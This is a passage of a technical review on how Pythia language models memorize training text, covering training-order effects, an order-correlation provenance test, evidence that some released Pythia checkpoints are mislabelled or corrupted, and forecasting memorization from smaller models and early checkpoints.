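The simplest estimate is the average performance on the batch minus the average performance on held-out texts, both at checkpoint c. Shuffling makes the two groups alike on average, but a small batch may happen to contain easier text. The held-out set may also differ systematically from the training data, for example if developers deduplicated only the training data.

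Difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics, deals with this by measuring both groups twice. With Ȳ for the average performance on a group, the estimate is

[Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_(g−1)(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_(g−1)(∞)]

The first bracket is the change in performance on the batch between the moment just before the model trains on it and checkpoint c. The second is the change on the held-out texts over the same period. The example below uses invented values.

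| Average log-likelihood per token | Just before step g | At checkpoint c | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in batch g | −2.50 | −2.40 | +0.10 |
| Held-out texts | −2.60 | −2.57 | +0.03 |

The held-out texts improve by 0.03 because the model gets better at predicting text in general. The batch improves by 0.10, so the estimated effect of training on it is 0.07, which makes the correct tokens about 7 percent more probable (e^0.07 ≈ 1.07). The simple comparison at checkpoint c would have given 0.17, because the texts in the batch were easier from the start.

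The method relies on two assumptions:

- **Parallel trends:** without training on the batch, the model's performance on it would have changed by the same amount as on the held-out texts. Random order makes this plausible. The two groups need not be equally difficult, as long as performance on them would have changed at the same rate.
- **No anticipation:** training on a text has no effect before it happens. This sounds obvious, but an earlier copy of the same text can raise the starting likelihood. The estimate then includes only what the later copy added.

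Lesci and colleagues used the deduplicated Pythia models to limit the influence of copies, although the training data for those models still contains near-copies. The method is more precise than the simple comparison if a text's likelihoods before and after training are strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance of its estimate is a fifth of the simple comparison's.

Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so Lesci and colleagues treated every 1,000 batches as one group and sampled 100 sequences from each. For comparison, they used 2,000 sequences from the Pile's validation set, which the Pythia developers had not used in training. Their main analysis covers models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters during the first epoch, up to step 95,000.

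The immediate effect of training on a group was strongest early in training, and it rose and fell with the learning rate. After the model trained on a group, the effect faded for about 25,000 steps and then levelled off. Larger models retained more of it, while the 70-million-parameter model retained nothing measurable. At the end of the first epoch, the most recent groups had the largest remaining effect, and many earlier groups had no statistically significant effect. The pattern was similar enough across model sizes that results from the 410-million-parameter model could be used to predict the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model.

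Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains both the strong early effect and its later disappearance. A high rate changes the weights a lot at each step, so the model learns more from the current batch but also overwrites more of what it learned before. At a low rate, new text has a weaker but longer-lasting effect. They advise developers to put text they don't want memorized in early batches. This advice contradicts what Biderman and colleagues concluded from the same family of models.

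### Whether late text is always remembered best

All Pythia models follow the same type of learning-rate schedule, so they can't show whether the learning rate causes the effect of order. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, varied the schedule. They measured how well finished models predict each batch of their own training data and plotted the error against the batch's position in training. If models retained all batches equally, the curve would be flat. They produced 600 such curves for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters.

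The finished model's error on training text varied with when the text appeared in training, and the best-retained text was not always the most recent. In one experiment, the learning rate dropped to 1 percent of its maximum after 70 percent of training, and the finished model had the lowest error on text from before the drop. When the learning rate fell steadily to zero, error was lowest on text from slightly before the end of training.

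Another influence is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so that the contribution of earlier updates fades. With learning rate η, weight decay λ and T training steps, the fraction of training over which the weights average their updates is roughly

τ = 1 ÷ (η × λ × T)

(This τ is unrelated to the memorization effect τ(g, c), and this λ to the Poisson average.) If η × λ is 0.0001, the weights average over about 10,000 steps, which is a tenth of a run of 100,000 steps. Bergsma and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay and batch size in turn, and found that runs with the same τ had curves of nearly the same shape, whichever setting they varied. The effect of order therefore depends on how developers configure training, and the advice to put sensitive text early may not carry over from Pythia to a model with a different schedule.

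The dip in the curves was also shallower in models trained on more tokens per parameter. This may help explain the difference between small and large Pythia models. They all train on about 300 billion tokens, which is 25 per parameter for the largest model and more than 4,000 for the smallest.

### Correlating likelihood with position

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the effect of training order to help developers test whether someone else's product runs on a copy of their model. The test checks whether the product's behavior reflects the order of the original model's training data. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment that has been erased and written on again.

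The test takes a random sample of training texts and measures the suspect model's log-likelihood for each. It then computes Spearman's rank correlation between likelihood and position in the training order. The correlation is 1 if likelihood always rises with position, −1 if it always falls, and close to 0 if there is no relation.

To judge whether a correlation could be due to chance, the developer can shuffle the positions many times and recompute the correlation each time. The p-value is essentially the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as high as the real one. Four texts, for example, have 24 possible orders. If the likelihoods rank the texts 1, 3, 2, 4 in order of training, the correlation is 0.8. Four of the 24 orders give 0.8 or more, so the p-value is 4 ÷ 24, or 0.17.

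This p-value is exact because the developer really did shuffle the data. If the suspect model is independent of the training run, every order was equally likely, whatever the texts contain. In practice Kuditipudi and colleagues did not need to reshuffle, because the distribution of a rank correlation under chance is already known. For a correlation ρ and n texts, they converted the result to a p-value using

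t = ρ × √((n − 2) ÷ (1 − ρ²))

Most of the correlations were between 0.001 and 0.1, which would be negligible in a small sample. The table shows the formula's output for a correlation of 0.01.

| Texts tested | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 8 × 10^−24 |

With enough texts, even a tiny correlation is practically impossible to attribute to chance, and Kuditipudi and colleagues tested up to a million per model. The p-value measures only how certain the effect is, but the size of the effect is the same in every row.

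### The standard twin as a control

The standard and deduplicated Pythia models trained on much of the same text in independent orders. Kuditipudi and colleagues took training texts of the deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter model and measured their likelihood under both that model and its standard counterpart. Under the deduplicated model, texts that came later in its training order had higher likelihood, while under the standard model the correlation with that order was close to zero. If the later texts had just been easier to predict, both models would have shown the trend.

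The standard twin also makes the test more sensitive. A text's log-likelihood depends far more on its difficulty than on its position in the training order, and subtracting the twin's log-likelihood removes most of the variation due to difficulty. With 20 million tokens, the p-value for the deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter model was 0.21 without a reference model, 0.008 with Meta's Llama 3 8B as the reference, and 8 × 10^−20 with the standard twin. Using smaller Pythia models as references gave p-values in between.

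Kuditipudi and colleagues then tested the other model sizes against both orders, using 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens. The table gives the p-values for two of these sizes.

| Model | Order of the standard corpus | Order of the deduplicated corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 12 billion | 1.3 × 10^−184 | 0.95 |
| Deduplicated, 12 billion | 0.93 | 7.6 × 10^−158 |
| Standard, 1.4 billion | 9.6 × 10^−24 | 0.15 |
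| Deduplicated, 1.4 billion | 0.96 | 5.4 × 10^−23 |

Each model's likelihoods correlate with the order of its own training data but not with the order of its twin's. This pattern is so regular that an exception at another size probably means a model is mislabelled. The correlation, estimated from the p-values, is about 0.09 for the standard 12-billion-parameter model and about 0.03 for the 1.4-billion-parameter one, which agrees with Lesci and colleagues' finding that larger models retain more.

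The trace of the training order also lasts a long time. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested a model trained on deduplicated data at step 140,000, using text from its first 70,000 steps. They could still detect the order of that text, with a p-value of about 2 × 10^−66, even though the model had since started a second epoch in a new order.

Lesci and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant remaining effect for many early groups. Their result doesn't show that the models had completely forgotten those texts, because each of their groups contained only 100 sequences, while this test combined 40,000. This test also suggests that the effect doesn't level off completely after 25,000 steps, or that text from different stages of training left traces of different strength to begin with.

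### Rare extractions and small shifts in likelihood

Biderman and colleagues found almost no effect of order, and Kuditipudi and colleagues found one that is beyond reasonable doubt. These results are compatible because the first study measured extraction and the second measured likelihood. The effect on likelihood is also slight. A correlation of 0.09 means that the later of two randomly chosen training texts has the higher likelihood, relative to the reference model, about 53 percent of the time.

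Such a shift rarely changes what a model outputs, because a higher probability affects greedy decoding only if it makes the correct token the most probable one. For a text to be extractable, the correct token must rank first at all 32 positions of the continuation. Most texts are far below this threshold and heavily repeated ones are often well above it, so only texts close to it can become extractable or stop being extractable.

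Lesci and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Biderman and colleagues to differences in metrics and statistical methods, and some of their results support this. When they replaced likelihood with the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly, which is a stricter measure but less strict than extraction, most of the immediate effect in the 410-million-parameter model disappeared.

A fair number of sequences do seem to lie near the threshold. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) repeated the extraction test on samples from the published list of sequences that Pythia memorized. Between 10 and 20 percent failed, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software. If differences that small can change the result, a slight effect of position could plausibly change it for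 some sequences too.

Eichin and colleagues also found a reason position might matter less for rare memorized text than the likelihood results suggest. They simulated a training step at successive checkpoints and estimated how updates from other data affect sequences that the finished model has memorized. Other data tended to undo the memorization of sequences with more than five copies, so the model had to keep relearning them, but the effect on rarer sequences averaged around zero. However, they studied only 32 sequences of each kind per model and chose only ones that the finished model could still reproduce. The sample therefore excludes rare texts that a model memorized early and then forgot, for which position would matter most.

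The evidence on order gives developers only limited guidance. Moving one copy of a widely repeated text will achieve little because the other copies remain. Placing a unique text early probably lowers its final likelihood in models trained like Pythia, but none of these experiments shows that this prevents extraction. A better test would count extractable single-copy texts by position and look for a trend, or insert texts at chosen points in training, as Hubble's developers did.

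## Whether the released twins are what their labels say

The order-correlation test can also check whether a model is labeled correctly, because a model's likelihoods should correlate with the order of the corpus it trained on. Of the original Pythia models that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested, only the current deduplicated model with 2.8 billion parameters fails. Lesci and colleagues had already left this size out of their 2024 analysis because its checkpoints and data order did not seem to match.

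| 2.8-billion-parameter model | p-value, order of standard corpus | p-value, order of deduplicated corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, current version | 5.1 × 10^−62 | 0.35 |
| Deduplicated, current version | 1.2 × 10^−60 | 0.91 |
| Deduplicated, first version | 0.73 | 3.3 × 10^−79 |

The current deduplicated model's likelihoods follow the order of the standard corpus more closely than chance can explain (p = 10^−60). Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that the model probably trained on the standard corpus, contrary to its documentation. The first version, which EleutherAI released before retraining the suite, matches its label. The test can't show whether EleutherAI trained the newer model on the wrong corpus or uploaded a standard model under the wrong name, but either error would give users a model trained on the standard corpus.

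### An attempt to repeat the training

In 2026 another researcher tested the label by repeating the start of training and described the test in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*. The author is identified only as William, in the site's name.

William loaded the published step-0 weights of the doubted model, trained them once on each corpus, and compared the results with EleutherAI's later checkpoint. If a is the list of all weights in the new model and b the same list for the published one, the two measures of similarity are

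cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

distance = √(sum of (a_i − b_i)² over all weights i)

Identical models have a cosine similarity of 1 and a distance of 0. William could not get an exact match with either corpus, mainly because of limited hardware. EleutherAI had trained this model size on 64 GPUs, each of which processed its share of a batch in one pass. With 8 or 16 GPUs, each had to process its share in several rounds and add up the results. Computers round after every addition, so grouping the additions differently gives slightly different sums, and these differences grow as training continues.

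| GPUs | Rounds per step | Distance, standard corpus | Distance, deduplicated corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| 8 | 16 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 32 | 3.75 | 3.93 |

Training on the standard corpus came closer to the published model every time. Cosine similarity gave the same ranking, but the values were almost equal (0.999994 and 0.999992 in the closest run). Changing the type of GPU or the software version changed the distances by at most 0.03, far less than the 0.27 gap between the corpora in that run.

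As a control, William did the same with the deduplicated 70-million-parameter model, whose label nobody had questioned. This time the deduplicated corpus came closer, with a distance of 113 after 1,000 steps, compared with 122 for the standard corpus. So the method doesn't always favour the standard corpus, although a control nearer in size to the doubted model would have been more convincing.

William also compared the doubted model with both first-version models at four points in training. It was closer to the standard one each time. At step 16,000, its cosine similarity was 0.50 with the standard model and 0.48 with the deduplicated one. The two first-version models also had a similarity of 0.48 with each other at that step, so the doubted model was about as far from the first deduplicated model as a standard model would be. William calls this comparison extremely noisy.

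The write-up describes the evidence as "convincing but not conclusive", and its shuffling experiments give a reason for caution. With the 70-million-parameter model, two different orders of the deduplicated corpus gave nearly the same distance at step 128, 3.89 and 3.93. A version of that corpus prepared another way gave 5.14, slightly worse than the standard corpus at 5.06. The distance therefore depends on how the corpus was prepared as well as on whether it was deduplicated.

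The experiment alone doesn't rule out that another version of the deduplicated corpus would have come even closer. The order-correlation test makes this unlikely, because it matched the model whose label is in doubt to the order of the standard corpus. Together, the two results leave little doubt that the label is wrong. Repeating the experiment on 64 GPUs could settle the question, since the right corpus in the right order should then reproduce the published weights almost exactly.

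### Corrupted files for the standard twin

William found five versions of the 2.8-billion-parameter models online. The first two are identical and have no apparent faults. In the third, every checkpoint of both twins is a copy of a final checkpoint from the first version. In the fourth and fifth, the standard files are corrupt. The deduplicated files are intact, though their training data is in doubt.

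The fifth generation is the one that researchers find under the model's ordinary name. It stores the standard model's weights in several file formats, with two different faults:

- Two formats contain the same weights at every checkpoint. These weights are almost those of the finished deduplicated model, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. For the first-version twins, the figure is about 0.45.
- A third format, which splits the weights across several files, contains an exact copy of the deduplicated model at each step.

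The first fault is easy to notice because the model never changes during training. The second is harder because the weights change between checkpoints, as they should. In either case, a researcher who compares the finished twins is comparing a model with a copy or near-copy of itself. That model apparently trained on the standard corpus, so neither twin is a deduplicated model. This would also explain why the two current models have such similar p-values in the order-correlation test.

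The faulty files may have been public for almost three years. The version history of one of them, in EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b* (2023), showed a single upload in June 2023 and no changes by June 2024.

EleutherAI helped with the 2026 experiment. One member confirmed which software the original training had used, and EleutherAI is fixing the corrupt files, according to a postscript to the write-up. It does not appear to have commented publicly on whether the deduplicated model is mislabelled.

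### Other inconsistencies in the suite

Two much smaller models, with 14 million and 31 million parameters, also had the wrong label for a time. EleutherAI added them after the original suite, at the request of interpretability researchers. According to *Pythia Paths* (2026), an outside audit of the released files, the models under the standard names had been trained on the deduplicated corpus. EleutherAI renamed them in late February 2026 and put standard models under the old names.

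This matters for research on chance variation because the published comparison of seeds used these models alongside nine further runs on the standard corpus. At these two sizes, the first run therefore differs from the other nine in training data as well as seed. EleutherAI's model card for *Pythia-14M-deduped* was still out of date in July 2026, stating that no standard version of that model existed.

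Some differences affect comparisons between sizes more than comparisons within a pair. According to a copy of EleutherAI's documentation on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the 1-billion-parameter model was trained in a number format called bf16, and all the others in fp16. Both formats use 16 bits, but bf16 covers a wider range of values with less precision. EleutherAI switched because training in fp16 had failed late. *Pythia Paths* adds that the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters started from a different kind of random initialization than the smaller ones. If both twins of a given size share these settings, comparing them is still fair, but a sudden change from one size to the next could come from the settings rather than the size.

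The Pythia files that most researchers use lack the optimizer states needed to continue training exactly from a checkpoint. Pythia was trained with a variant of Adam, which computes each update from running averages of past gradients and of their squares. A gradient measures how the prediction error on a batch would change with a small change in each weight. Eichin and colleagues write that Pythia doesn't provide these states, so they left out one average and estimated the other. However, EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* lists the states in a separate release in the original training format. *Pythia Paths* found such files for other sizes too, but with inconsistent naming and coverage, and warns that their presence doesn't prove that exact continuation works. William didn't need the saved states, because both averages are still zero at step 0.

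### Extractable sequences that fail a second test

Eichin and colleagues retested samples from Biderman and colleagues' published lists of memorized sequences, and 10 to 20 percent of the sequences failed the retest. The models still predicted nearly all the individual tokens correctly, so Eichin's team suspects that small numerical differences caused the failures.

Very few wrong tokens are enough to cause this many failures, because all 32 tokens of the continuation must match. Suppose that each token has a 99.5 percent chance of coming out the same on a different machine, independently of the others. The chance that all 32 do is

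0.995^32 ≈ 0.85

so about 15 percent of the sequences would fail.

The failures don't necessarily mean that the published totals are 10 to 20 percent too high. The lists contain only sequences that passed the first test, so retesting them can remove sequences but not add any. Some sequences that narrowly failed the first test would presumably pass on the new machine, so the total might change little while the list changes noticeably. This affects studies that select particular sequences from the lists more than studies that use only the totals. Eichin and colleagues question whether such a strict test is a robust definition of memorization.

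### Which results depend on the doubtful pair

Comparisons of the current 2.8-billion-parameter twins are unreliable evidence about deduplication. They would tend to show no effect even if deduplication has one. Studies that use the published data order to look up what the deduplicated model had trained on by a given step may also be wrong, because they would retrieve text that the model saw at another time or not at all.

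Trends across the eight deduplicated models are less vulnerable to mislabeling. If one of the eight is really a standard model, it might memorize a little more than its size would suggest, but researchers can drop it and see whether the trend remains. The finished standard model may be usable on its own, since its weights seem to come from training on the standard corpus, but its intermediate checkpoints are not safe to use.

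Much of the evidence on Pythia doesn't involve this size. The extraction rate of 1.62 percent comes from the 12-billion-parameter model, and Vera Zúñiga's comparison of twins used the 410-million-parameter pair. Lesci and colleagues excluded the doubtful size, and Eichin and colleagues included it but focus on the 1-billion-parameter model. The order-correlation test supports the labels of the pairs with 1.4, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. It also supports the labels of the 1-billion-parameter pair, but that result comes only from copies that other developers had trained further.

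In other papers, "Pythia 2.8B" could refer to the sound first version or to one of the faulty later files. To tell whether the results are affected, readers need to know which one the researchers loaded.

### One run per condition

Even when both labels are correct, the gap between twins combines the effect of the data with chance. If reruns of the same recipe vary with standard deviation σ, the difference between two single runs varies by

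√(σ² + σ²) = √2 × σ ≈ 1.4σ

even when the change in the data has no effect. Suppose that extraction rates vary between reruns with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. A gap of 0.07 points between twins would then be unremarkable. Testing more sequences doesn't solve this, because it only measures the same two models more precisely. A single pair also provides no estimate of σ.

The 2.8-billion-parameter models give a rough idea of how far two runs can diverge. If the doubted model did train on the standard corpus, it and the first standard model are two runs on the same data, apparently from the same starting weights. Yet their cosine similarity at step 16,000 was only 0.50, hardly more than the 0.48 between the first-version twins, which trained on different corpora. Repeating the training would then have changed the weights almost as much as changing the data did. Models with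 very different weights can still behave alike, and EleutherAI reports that retraining the suite did not affect benchmark performance.

The range of sizes partly substitutes for repeated runs. If chance alone decided which twin memorized more, the probability that the same version would memorize more in all eight pairs would be 2 × (1/2)^8, or 1 in 128. Without the doubtful pair, it would be 1 in 64. But the pairs are not independent, because all the standard models share one data order and all the deduplicated models share another. A quirk of either order could make the same version memorize more in every pair.

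### Checks before using a pair

Most of these faults are detectable without training a model. A careful user could take the following steps:

1. Record the exact version and a checksum of the weight files, as well as the model's name. *Pythia Paths* found that two supposedly identical releases of the final deduplicated 70-million-parameter model matched in one file format but not in another.
2. Compare the weights of the twins with each other and across checkpoints. A cosine similarity close to 1 between finished twins suggests a copy, and weights that never change between steps indicate a corrupt release.
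3. Run the order-correlation test on both twins with both data orders. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, Kuditipudi and colleagues needed about 75 minutes on one GPU to process a million short sequences, and a tenth of that number gave clear results. The reference model should be a different size if the twins might be copies, because subtracting a copy's likelihoods would remove the signal.
4. Retest any published list of extractable sequences, using the same hardware, software and number format for both twins, and report how many fail.
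5. Repeat the comparison at other sizes, and use runs with different seeds to estimate chance variation where they exist.

The first-version pair is the best available substitute for the 2.8-billion-parameter size. According to EleutherAI's list of changes, this size already had the current batch size and learning-rate schedule, so the main differences are the missing early checkpoints and a different implementation of attention. But the first versions with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters used batches twice as large as the current ones, and *Pythia Paths* notes that their step labels are double the real number of updates.

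## Memorization across checkpoints and model sizes

Because the Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order, researchers can check, sequence by sequence, whether a small model memorized the same text as a large one. If small models do memorize the same text, a developer could train one to predict what a larger, more expensive model will memorize.

### Forecasts from smaller models

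Biderman and colleagues tested this idea in their 2023 paper on predicting memorization. They considered an engineer whose corpus contains some text that the finished model shouldn't reproduce, such as personal details that a filter missed or copyrighted material that is useful for training. The engineer first trains a smaller model on the corpus and runs the 32-token extraction test on it. If the small model completes a sequence, the engineer predicts that the large model will complete it too.

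Two ratios measure how good these predictions are:

precision = (sequences both models memorized) ÷ (sequences the small model memorized)

recall = (sequences both models memorized) ÷ (sequences the large model memorized)

The table shows results for predicting what the 12-billion-parameter model memorizes. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and all the models process the same number of tokens, so the compute for each trial run is proportional to the model's size.

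| Trial model | Cost relative to 12B | Precision, standard | Recall, standard | Precision, deduplicated | Recall, deduplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 | 0.952 | 0.218 |
| 160M | 1.3% | 0.948 | 0.289 | 0.943 | 0.304 |
| 410M | 3.4% | 0.940 | 0.401 | 0.939 | 0.422 |
| 1B | 8% | 0.931 | 0.512 | 0.927 | 0.531 |
| 1.4B | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 | 0.924 | 0.535 |
| 2.8B | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 | 0.912 | 0.675 |
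| 6.9B | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 | 0.891 | 0.807 |

Precision is high in every row, so the large model memorizes nearly everything a small one does. Recall is much lower because the large model also memorizes much that the small one doesn't. The deduplicated models show the same pattern, and dropping the doubtful 2.8-billion-parameter size wouldn't change it.

Suppose the 12-billion-parameter model memorizes 1,000 private strings. A trial run with the standard 1.4-billion-parameter model would flag about 554 of them and miss the other 446. It would also flag about 44 strings that the large model doesn't memorize.

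The 446 missed strings are a much bigger problem than the 44 false alarms. With a false alarm, the engineer loses a few harmless strings or, at worst, a trial model that took little compute to train. The engineer discovers a missed string only after the full training run, when the finished model can already leak it. This is why Biderman and colleagues care more about recall and would accept low precision to get it. Recall alone isn't enough, though, since flagging the entire corpus would give a recall of 1 without identifying which strings the model will memorize.

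The result doesn't depend much on the length of the test. With twice as many tokens to match, recall from the 1.4-billion-parameter model fell only from 0.554 to 0.497. The largest model's memorization scores spiked sharply at 1, whereas Biderman and colleagues had expected scores to fall off roughly exponentially, as they would if a model had a constant chance of getting each further token right. They concluded that a typical memorized sequence continues correctly well past the 32 tokens of the test.

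Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, tracked how memorization of the same sequences changed between deduplicated Pythia models, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and from 2.8 billion to 12 billion. More than 90 percent of highly memorized sequences stayed highly memorized in the larger model, but a few dropped to a low score, which suggests that chance plays some part. Both comparisons include the 2.8 billion size, whose label is in doubt.

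### Forecasts from earlier checkpoints

An engineer could instead begin the full run, test an early checkpoint and stop if the model has memorized something it shouldn't have. Biderman and colleagues tried this with six checkpoints, using the first 23 million training sequences because the earliest checkpoint had been trained only on those. The table gives each checkpoint's recall, which is the share of the sequences memorized by the fully trained model that the checkpoint had already memorized.

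| Training completed | 6.9B, standard | 12B, standard | 12B, deduplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.513 | 0.500 | 0.523 |
| 30% | 0.587 | 0.575 | 0.595 |
| 44% | 0.658 | 0.641 | 0.658 |
| 58% | 0.721 | 0.711 | 0.724 |
| 72% | 0.816 | 0.809 | 0.820 |
| 86% | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.920 |

Precision was between 0.91 and 0.95 at every checkpoint, but recall passed 0.9 only after most of the training compute had been used. An earlier draft of the paper reported substantially higher recall for these checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code, and correcting it changed the paper's conclusions.

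The corrected figures suggest that a finished smaller model is a better predictor than a partly trained larger one that has used the same amount of computation. At 58 percent of its training, the 12-billion-parameter model has used about as much computation as the finished 6.9-billion-parameter model, but its recall is 0.711, compared with 0.795 for the smaller model. The comparison is slightly uneven because the checkpoint figures cover only the first 23 million sequences. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, cites the 2023 study as showing that checkpoints predict better than smaller finished models, but the published tables suggest the opposite.

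The best size for a trial model also depends on the compute budget. Below about 1 percent of the large model's computation, larger trial models trained briefly gave higher recall than smaller ones trained for longer. From 1 percent to 10 percent, model size made no difference, and above 10 percent the smallest model trained with that budget did best.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

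A recall of 0.554 is an average over everything the large model memorized, and most of that is nothing like a private string. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divided the extractable sequences of the deduplicated Pythia models into three categories:

- **Recitation:** the sequence has at least six copies in the corpus. Typical examples are Bible verses, software licences and the standard code of web pages.
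- **Reconstruction:** the sequence has fewer copies but follows a simple template, either a short repeating pattern or numbers that rise in equal steps, such as "181 182 183".
- **Recollection:** the sequence has fewer than six copies and fits neither template.

The threshold of six copies came from comparing the perplexity of memorized and unmemorized sequences with the same number of copies. The two groups differed most at six copies and hardly at all when the number was very high. Thresholds of more than one copy or more than ten didn't generally give better predictions.

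| Model | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 362,550 | 30,430 | 18,468 |
| 1.4B | 887,549 | 49,435 | 111,120 |
| 6.9B | 1,416,014 | 53,968 | 210,314 |
| 12B | 1,566,369 | 55,114 | 249,733 |
| Growth from 70M to 12B | 4.3 times | 1.8 times | 13.5 times |

Recitation makes up most of the total at every size, but recollection grows fastest. Reconstruction barely grows, because even the smallest model can continue most simple templates.

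These counts make the forecasting results look worse for privacy. A trial model can't flag more sequences than it memorizes, so its recall in each category is at most its count divided by the large model's count. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this limit is 90 percent for reconstruction, 57 percent for recitation and 44 percent for recollection. For the smallest model, the limit for recollection is 7 percent. If the 1,000 private strings in the earlier example are rare text, the 1.4-billion-parameter trial run would find at most about 445 of them.

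The paper's percentages for the largest model don't match its counts. It gives the share of recollection as 11.34 percent, but 249,733 out of 1,871,216 sequences is 13.3 percent. The printed percentages also show reconstruction rising from 3.0 to 4.1 percent over the last seventh of training, and Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the model may have had a breakthrough in generalizing more complex templates. But the final share calculated from the counts is 2.9 percent, so reconstruction did not jump.

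In the same counts, the number of sequences that the 12-billion-parameter model could reproduce grew more than elevenfold between 16 percent and 100 percent of training, while the amount of text it had trained on grew about sixfold. The number of sequences grew faster than the amount of text, although Prashanth and colleagues describe its growth as sub-linear. The model must therefore have become able to reproduce some sequences long after it first trained on them, which agrees with the low recall of early checkpoints. Recollection grew fourteenfold, so repeated exposure to very common text can't be the whole explanation.

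Much of the recollected text is rare only in its exact wording. The published examples include a Bible passage in a particular translation and a list of legal criteria with one court's paragraph numbers. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the model memorizes the small differences between such versions. In their data, however, rare sequences with many close matches were no more likely to be memorized than others, and sometimes less likely. This is hard to reconcile with Shilov and colleagues' experiment, in which near-copies reinforced one another. However, a correlation in natural text is weaker evidence than an experiment that inserts passages.

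"Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect" tests whether its categories are useful by training a separate statistical model for each one to predict which sequences Pythia would memorize. Together, the three models were more accurate than a single model trained on all text, although their precision was low for recollection. The models also relied on different properties of the text. Additional copies made memorization more likely for text with fewer than six copies but made almost no difference beyond that number. Rare text was less likely to be memorized if it contained rare tokens. An unusual prompt made memorization more likely for everything except templates, probably because unusual wording tends to have only one continuation in the corpus.

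### What one training step does to a memorized text

Counts of copies don't explain why a model memorizes one rare sequence and not another. Eichin and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training steps themselves, by splitting the change in a model's loss (its prediction error) on a text into contributions from different parts of an update. The parts are the individual training sequences in the batch, the momentum carried over from earlier steps, and weight decay. For a text x and one part of the update u, the contribution is

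contribution = −(sensitivity) × (update size) × (alignment)

or in symbols

I(x) = −‖Φ(x)‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ(x), u)

Φ(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones. Its length, the sensitivity, measures how strongly the loss on x responds to changes in the weights. The length of u measures how far this part of the update moves the weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between Φ(x) and u. It ranges from 1, when the update reduces the loss on x as directly as possible, to −1, when it increases that loss as directly as possible. Positive alignment lowers the loss because the formula subtracts u from the weights.

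As an example with invented numbers, suppose the sensitivity is 4 and the update size is 0.05. With an alignment of 0.3, the contribution to the loss on x is −4 × 0.05 × 0.3 = −0.06, so the model gets better at predicting x. If an update from another document has the same size but an alignment of −0.1, the loss on x rises by 0.02 and the model forgets a little of x.

Eichin and colleagues applied this to four groups of 32 sequences from each deduplicated model they studied, after filtering out code and repetitive text. The table shows how well each sequence aligned with the update from training on it, for the 1-billion-parameter model through most of training.

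| Group | Copies | Extractable at the end | Alignment with its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | more than 5 | yes | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Recollected | 5 or fewer | yes | about 0.25 |
| Control, duplicated | more than 5 | no | about 0.18 |
| Control, rare | 5 or fewer | no | about 0.18 |

Training on a recited sequence moves the weights in a direction about twice as well aligned with that sequence as in the control groups. The control groups have almost the same alignment as each other, so the number of copies alone doesn't produce high alignment. The sequence's own alignment was highest in the model's lower layers, where other data also caused most of the forgetting of recited text.

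These updates are simulated. The researchers added the chosen sequences to a batch from the end of the training data and calculated the step that would have followed at each checkpoint. They also had to work without the saved optimizer states, which could bias the results.

### How early the groups separate

The recited sequences had a lower loss than the control groups from about step 256, and the recollected sequences did from about step 1,000, both within the first 1 percent of training. By step 10,000, the 1-billion-parameter model correctly predicted more than 80 percent of the tokens in the memorized sequences, almost double the share for the control groups. Eichin and colleagues conclude that much of the memorization happens early in training.

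The random order of the data suggests another explanation. The first pass through the deduplicated corpus takes about 98,700 steps, so each copy of a text has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in the first 1,000 steps. A text with five copies has about a 5 percent chance of appearing at least once in those steps. At least 19 in 20 of the recollected sequences would therefore have had a lower loss before the model had trained on an exact copy of them. By step 10,000, the chance for a text with five copies is still only about 40 percent.

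The early gap must then come mostly from something other than memorization of the exact sequences. These texts are probably easier to predict, or the model had already trained on similar ones. The early results are therefore better evidence of which sequences a model is likely to memorize later than of when it memorizes them. Researchers could train a twin without these sequences to measure how much of the gap remains.

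The group differences were large enough to predict memorization with a simple linear classifier. Eichin and colleagues trained it on most of the 128 sequences, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every sequence had been tested. The classifier used the loss at a single checkpoint, the measures from the decomposition, or both.

| Model and step | Loss only | Loss and decomposition |
|---|---|---|
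| 1B, step 10,000 | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| 6.9B, step 10,000 | 77.3% | 88.3% |

With both kinds of information, accuracy for the 1-billion-parameter model reached 96.1 percent at step 40,000. The decomposition helped more with the larger model, where the loss alone was less informative because the model also predicts unmemorized text well. But with 128 sequences, the improvement for the 1-billion-parameter model at step 10,000 was only eight more correct answers.

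### Whether this contradicts the 2023 forecasts

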